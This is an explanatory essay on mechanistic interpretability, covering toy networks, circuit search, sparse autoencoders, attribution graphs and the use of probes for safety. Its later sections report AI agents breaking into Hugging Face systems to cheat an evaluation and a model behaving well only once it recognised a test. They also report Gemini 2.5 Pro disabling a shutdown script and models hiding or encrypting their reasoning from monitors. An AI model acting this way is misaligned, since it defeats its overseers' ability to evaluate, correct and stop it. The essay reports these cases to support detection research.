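For the digit classifier, this description is short only if we leave out the data. The 60,000 training images contain about 47 million pixel values, roughly 3,600 times the number of parameters. For modular addition, a single formula generates the data, so the entire recipe, including the seed for the random starting weights, would fit on a page and determine all 227,000 parameters. The recipe compresses the network very well, but a person could read the whole page without learning that the trained network adds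 angles. As with the zip file, a reader has to unpack the recipe, in this case by training the network, and then still has to explain the result.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a language people can use to describe trained networks. Their practical test for such a language is whether people could use it to write powerful networks directly, without training. GPT-6 Astra could write a good network for Breakout but not for handwritten digits. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's distinction between simple domains, where people can build good models, and complicated ones such as image recognition.

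### A network that works is not yet a theory

Psychologists had a related dispute in the 1990s, when some used small networks to model human thought. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that such networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. A network that reproduces people's behaviour does not show how people produce it.

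In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green makes a similar argument by imagining a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict whether political unrest will end in revolution. The network predicts very well, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions, and certainly not that they involve 72 factors. In an ordinary theory of memory, the short-term store has a particular job, and removing it would remove particular predictions. But if someone asked why a network contains unit 123, Green thinks the answer would probably be "No reason in particular." He concludes that a simulation adds to knowledge only if someone can interpret what happens inside it.

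*Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) presents the more favourable view that network research supplies a few general principles that apply in many areas. This view resembles Lillicrap and Kording's preference for learning rules over weights and has the same limitation, because knowing the general principles isn't enough to work out what a particular network does.

Green's condition can be met. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes work by Gonçalves and Welchman, who trained a network to judge depth from a pair of images, one for each eye. The network had to work out which points in the two images belonged to the same object. When the researchers traced its weights, they found that it mainly used negative weights to suppress false matches, rather than looking for matching points as one might expect. Scientists can then test this idea about vision in brains.

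Understanding a network is different from understanding what it models. People understood addition before anyone could explain the modular addition network. Casper made the converse point that explaining his transformer, which largely interpolates, would not have revealed the rule behind its labels.

### How hard is the search for a computer?

A computer might search for an explanation that people lack the patience or the ideas to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation such searches need. In one task, the computer receives a layered network, an input and a number u. It has to find a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or report that there is none.

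Finding the smallest circuit in the digit classifier by trying every subset of its 32 hidden units takes about 4.3 billion runs, which is feasible. The 512 ReLU units of the modular addition network have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, too many to try. A cleverer method could skip most of them, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the task are NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had reached a similar conclusion for abstract models of brains.

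Adolfi and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently do a less ambitious search, for a circuit that contains at least one unit known to be essential but may also contain unnecessary ones. Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as unit A or unit B is present, while unit D does nothing. Removing A leaves the answer unchanged, but removing B as well changes it. The units left after removing A, B and D, therefore form a working circuit in which B is essential. This search takes at most one run per unit, whereas the work of checking every subset doubles with each added unit. But the circuit still includes D, and a search that removed B first would have identified A as essential instead.

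A proof of NP-hardness only shows that the search would be slow for some networks, which may look nothing like the ones that training produces. Finding the best possible weights is also NP-hard in general, yet backpropagation routinely finds good ones. There is also direct evidence of structure in trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that researchers can reverse-engineer some of their mechanisms, though mostly in small models or on narrow tasks. And an explanation doesn't have to involve the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network does modular addition without proving that no smaller set of units would do.

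Adolfi and colleagues give two reasons for studying worst cases. Researchers know too little about trained networks to say which assumptions would make the search easy, and experiments with existing methods suggest that real problems are at least as hard as the theory implies. The first reason is fair, but the second is less convincing because a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have behaviours that nobody could find efficiently, even with access to all the weights. This limit matters most when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour, since ordinary training is not designed to hide behaviours.

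### Three diagnoses

Someone who has full access to a network but cannot explain it may be missing a concept, may be looking for a short description that does not exist, or may need to do a search that would take too long.

The pizza algorithm was a missing concept until Zhong and colleagues described it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts like this, which people can learn, from "alien" concepts that no human could grasp. They conjecture that alien concepts play little or no part in how AI systems work, and call this explanatory optimism. They offer no argument for it, although they think interpretability depends on at least a weak version of it. Small networks have not produced a clear example of an alien concept, but it is unclear how anyone would recognise one.

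Some networks provably have no short description. Suppose a network is trained to memorise random labels from 0 to 9 for 1,000 images. Recording those labels takes 1,000 × log₂ 10, or about 3,322 bits on average, and no new concept can reduce that. Networks trained on tasks with real regularities can have shorter descriptions. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), grokking usually comes with a fall in the network's complexity, as a more compact solution replaces the memorised examples.

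A network can also have a short description at one level of accuracy and none at a higher one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Comparing each image with the average image of each digit classifies most of MNIST correctly, but nobody knows how many more rules would be needed to explain a trained network's higher accuracy. Lillicrap and Kording think Go is similar, because however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information.

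In other cases, a short description exists that people could follow, but finding it takes too long. A long random trigger for Jane Street's network would have fitted on a scrap of paper, but no search could have found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism allows for this, because it requires only that an explanation exists whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. A collection of traces doesn't meet that requirement, because it needs a new entry for every input.

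Researchers may fail to explain a network because they lack a concept, because the search is too large, or because no short description exists. They can confirm either of the first two by eventually finding an explanation, but a continued failure to find one is much harder to interpret. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for proofs that some networks have no meaningful explanation, but there is no general test, because no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest description for arbitrary data. ARC's 432-parameter network could be a case of any of the three. If new concepts and larger searches both fail on it, researchers still won't know whether a short description exists.

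## How much of this carries over to frontier models?

One simple inference from ARC's result is that if researchers can't explain a network with 432 parameters, they can't explain one with hundreds of billions. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, can do the toy networks' tasks, such as finding the second-largest of ten numbers, adding modulo 113 and reading a handwritten 7. A full account of a frontier model would have to explain how it does each of these tasks and everything else it can do, which looks hopeless if nobody can explain a network that only finds second-largest numbers.

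The chatbot's way of finding the number could be easier to explain than the small network's, and the inference assumes that it isn't. ARC's trained network has 16 hidden units, while the readable version that ARC built by hand needs 22 and makes fewer mistakes. A larger network would have room for the readable method. The modular addition transformer is far larger than ARC's network and much better understood. But a larger network won't necessarily learn a readable method. When Zhong and colleagues trained deeper transformers on modular addition, fewer of them arranged the numbers in circles.

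The training data matter too. ARC's network saw only lists of random numbers, so its units can only represent relations between numbers in a list. A language model learns from text people wrote, and its individual features are easier to label because people already have names for much of what is in that text, such as quotation marks, cities and emotions. But the model also learns many facts that can't be summarised, like Lillicrap and Kording's red balloons, which makes it harder to describe as a whole.

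Some questions may even get easier as networks grow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to their complexity, since researchers can already measure every weight and gradient. It expects the right theory for realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, much as temperature describes a room full of air but not five molecules. Similarly, ARC found that its method's advantage over sampling grew with width in random networks. But a theory of this kind mostly predicts aggregates, such as a network's average error, and would not reveal whether a particular model has a hidden trigger.

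The inference from a 432-parameter network to frontier models is therefore strongest for complete accounts, though it is not a proof. It is weak evidence about partial accounts, which may be enough for many purposes. Researchers have to check case by case whether partial accounts of toy networks carry over.

### Sparse autoencoders on large models

Superposition is the toy-model result that has most influenced work on large models. If a model stores its features as overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder might recover them. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. When the researchers held that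 feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Work on toy models had predicted directions with a single meaning, and this one also affected what the model wrote.

In the same study, about 65 per cent of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million word fragments. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which had 16 million features, missed some of the information the model uses. When OpenAI replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

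*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations with few active features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a lower error meant. Korznikov and colleagues' tests on toy data later showed that it might mean little.

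The Google DeepMind team learned more when it tested autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a given person. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset of examples instead.

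Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Another is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for dogs might be off for golden retrievers because the feature for golden retrievers already includes the dog direction. Someone using the dog feature as a detector would then miss those dogs.

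### Addition in a language model

Modular addition offers a closer test because language models can add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with six to eight billion parameters as they added numbers below 100. The models represented each number partly by its size, along a line, and partly by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the line and circles form a helix. To add two numbers, the models add their angles on the circles, as Nanda and colleagues' network does.

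| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last row would be enough with perfect precision, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error changes the answer. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, which determines the last digit far more reliably.

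The toy network used frequencies such as 14 and 41, which have no obvious meaning to people. The language models' periods suit decimal numbers, as one would expect from their training text. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew to look for circles because of the toy network, but it did not show them how the language models' units combine the angles, and they could not work that out.

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, among other models, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), but described its arithmetic differently. They found a "bag of heuristics" made up of many units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of matching answers. One unit might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Together the units usually produce the right sum, though none does so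 alone.

The two accounts may be compatible, like those of the permutation networks. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 could be using the circle with period 10. Neither account is as complete as the one for modular addition, where formulas could replace most of the units. Circular number codes have carried over to language models, but the single neat procedure so far has not.

### What an attribution graph explains

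Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a production model. In March 2025, its series of interpretability papers, the Transformer Circuits Thread, published *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced a way to trace the steps behind a model's response to one prompt. The researchers train a substitute for part of the model, made of sparse features that are easier to label. For a given prompt, they hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add correction terms wherever the substitute differs from the original. The influence of one feature on another is then an activation times a weight. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these influences.

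The result is a weighted sum that applies to one input, much like the exact description of the digit classifier within one linear region. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum as about 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the paths the researchers had traced.

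Some graphs also passed intervention tests. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, they had described only a small fraction of the model's mechanism. A quarter is a respectable rate for a model of that size, and reporting it is useful because researchers in this field seldom count their failures. But the team chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so other prompts could give a very different rate.

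### Full understanding or useful tools?

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He and his colleagues wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to explain why they had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI. They were disappointed with the progress of the ambitious approach, including their own, and they give several reasons why complete understanding still seems far off:

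- Features can be in superposition across several layers at once.
- Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves: when a researcher ablates one part, other parts make up for it. This is the problem of redundant units on a much larger scale.
- A chatbot chooses each word partly at random and feeds it back in, and it may also use other software. A long answer therefore takes thousands of linked runs of the network, while most small-network studies explain a single run.

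*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task on today's models that would show real progress, then trying the method that takes the least effort first. It aims for research that is useful within about ten years, and favours quick results because very capable AI might arrive in two to five. It warns that researchers who study toy models, or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It doesn't rule out such models, but asks for a more convincing reason to study them. It also names superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across architectures.

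Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares such understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing at each step. Without one, programmers scatter print statements through the code and learn a little from each. Gao also thinks that knowing why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

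Gao writes that the strictest tests researchers can devise give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". He takes this as a reason to keep raising the standard, and points to progress on weaker tests. A well-known 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name involved over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) and left out the model's ordinary units. The sparse models' circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and units. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is awkward because the sparse models are new and were built to be readable.

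His plan is to start with a small model. Researchers would make an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and use what they learned to make an interpretable GPT-2. Recurring patterns might allow faster methods at each step. Evidence from the smallest networks is mixed on whether patterns recur. Circles appear both in networks trained on modular addition and in language models, but Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their permutation networks, so a pattern found in one network may be missing from the next.

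The two camps also disagree about how to judge interpretability work. Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao wants to judge it by whether an explanation survives increasingly strict checks. The permutation networks support Gao, since every explanation of them looked good until someone tried to turn it into a proof. But an explanation that fails such a test can still be useful, which is what Google DeepMind's argument depends on.

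A third group doubts that we can learn much about either plan from successes on toy models. Casper criticises researchers for choosing tasks whose answers they already know how to find. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related criticism in 2025. According to Glitchwire's *Rethinking mechanistic interpretability in AI*, he suggests that the field attracts "neats", a term from early AI research for people who prefer clean formal theories to messy systems, and that they may favour the mechanistic approach because it suits their taste. He would rather work with a model's representations of whole concepts without first tracing every mechanism beneath them.

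Casper's charge is easier to test than Hendrycks's, and Casper's own puzzles provide a test. The solvers recovered one rule and explained much of a network that had not learned the other rule. That is a better result than Casper's charge would suggest, but a worse one than the modular addition work would suggest. Hendrycks may be right about many researchers' taste, but their taste doesn't determine whether their explanations are correct. OpenAI's bracket circuit, for example, is neat, and it also predicted mistakes that nobody had seen.

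By the end of 2026, the pragmatic position had gained support in the largest companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier described the goal as a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research, including at levels of abstraction above individual components. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the company's programme "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go before it explains OpenAI's most powerful models.

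Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the demand for interpretability. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People need answers to these problems sooner than complete reverse-engineering could provide them.

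### Detecting a known property

The simplest safety task is to check for something a researcher can already describe. A probe does this with a weighted sum of a model's activations:

score = w · a + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the bias b to examples with and without the property, and the probe triggers an alarm when the score is high. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations a. Google DeepMind recommends probes as a first check that can run all the time, backed up by checks that need more computation.

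Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating. In its example, from July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies such behaviour and says its probes can detect it in real time.

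Once researchers have found a direction for a property, they can also subtract it from a model's activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. To find a direction for being tested, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts. If the activations were (5, 2) on a prompt that looked like a test and (3, 2) on one that did not, the direction would be the difference, (2, 0). Subtracting such a direction while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 per cent.

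Google DeepMind considers this a prime example of the pragmatic approach. A direction from one pair of prompts worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders, and the team didn't need to understand the rest of the model. The team says the main difficulty is showing that the behaviour changed because the model's awareness of the test was removed, and not because of a side effect.

Small networks suggest how detectors of this kind could fail. In the pentagon network, features A and C together produce exactly the activations of a weak B, so even a perfect probe for B raises a false alarm. A probe may also pick up a feature that the model never uses, as Hänni and colleagues' result on random weights implies. Probes can still be useful, but they need testing on unusual combinations of features. Otherwise, a probe could fail like the lie detector described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,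 which catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and so would do very well on a benchmark but miss a strategic liar.

### Explaining one output

After an incident, investigators need to know why a model did what it did, but they don't always need to examine its internals to find out. Google DeepMind studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation correctly predicted behavior under new conditions, which many explanations based on circuits have not done.

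When a model's written reasoning is incomplete or misleading, researchers turn to its activations, but the number of them is a problem. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how researchers at Anthropic use sparse autoencoders. The researchers pick a worrying transcript, look for the important active features, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. But an autoencoder gives a separate list of features for every word fragment. If 50 features are active on each fragment, a reply of 500 fragments has 25,000 activations to read, many of them about grammar. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the report released with the model, Anthropic narrowed the search by comparing contrasting prompts.

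Der and colleagues instead averaged the activations over a whole reply before training the autoencoder, which would leave 50 features in this example. They tried this on a model that had named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged features as the better description 77 per cent of the time. But averaging discards detail, so when the judge had to pick the right reply out of ten, it succeeded only 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95 per cent with the ordinary ones.

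*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. The method trains one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

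The training requires only that the second copy can reconstruct the activation from the descriptions, not that the descriptions are true. Experiments on toy data have shown that good reconstructions can come from the wrong features, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were right to check their findings with independent methods. They also tested the tool on a model that had been deliberately misaligned. AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at finding out what was wrong. This is Casper's kind of test, in which somebody knows the answer but the investigator doesn't choose it.

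The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's tools, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, so effects that are positive in some places and negative in others can cancel. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report a version that groups similar activations, fits a table to each group and mostly discards the groups with poor readouts. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still uses one fixed table per layer.

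For investigating incidents, the main lesson from small networks is that many different explanations can pass the usual tests. The XOR networks had thousands of explanations that did. An investigator who finds one plausible explanation for an incident should therefore look for a second, and for a prompt on which the two predict different behaviour.

### Ruling out an unknown behaviour

It is much harder to show that a model will never do something harmful that nobody has thought of. If an explanation correctly predicts 99.99 per cent of a model's replies, and the model gives a billion replies a day, the explanation is wrong about 100,000 replies a day. A rare harmful behaviour could occur only in those replies.

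The difficulty of finding a rare or hidden behaviour doesn't depend on a network's size, so the small-network results bear on it most directly. Alex could find the trigger of Jane Street's network only by guessing, and ARC cannot yet deduce how often its 432-parameter network is wrong, let alone rule out a particular rare mistake. In a frontier model, such a behaviour could be in many more places, and a sufficiently capable model might conceal its reasoning on purpose, for example by encrypting its thoughts, as one reader suggested in reply to Gao's post.

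Another reader argued that people cannot completely answer even a single question about a model. To be certain why a model behaves as it does in one situation, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer, which would require accounting for all its detail. The reader thought that approximate arguments might do better than current tools, but had become less hopeful because of self-repair. Gao says that full understanding might not be possible.

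Google DeepMind no longer aims for this kind of assurance. It describes its goal as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", meaning that it wants enough evidence to tell whether a model was scheming or merely confused in a particular case. That seems a sensible use of methods that explain some outputs well and others not at all, but it leaves open what to conclude when an investigation finds nothing. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. Anyone who mistook a pizza network for a clock network would have had this false confidence.
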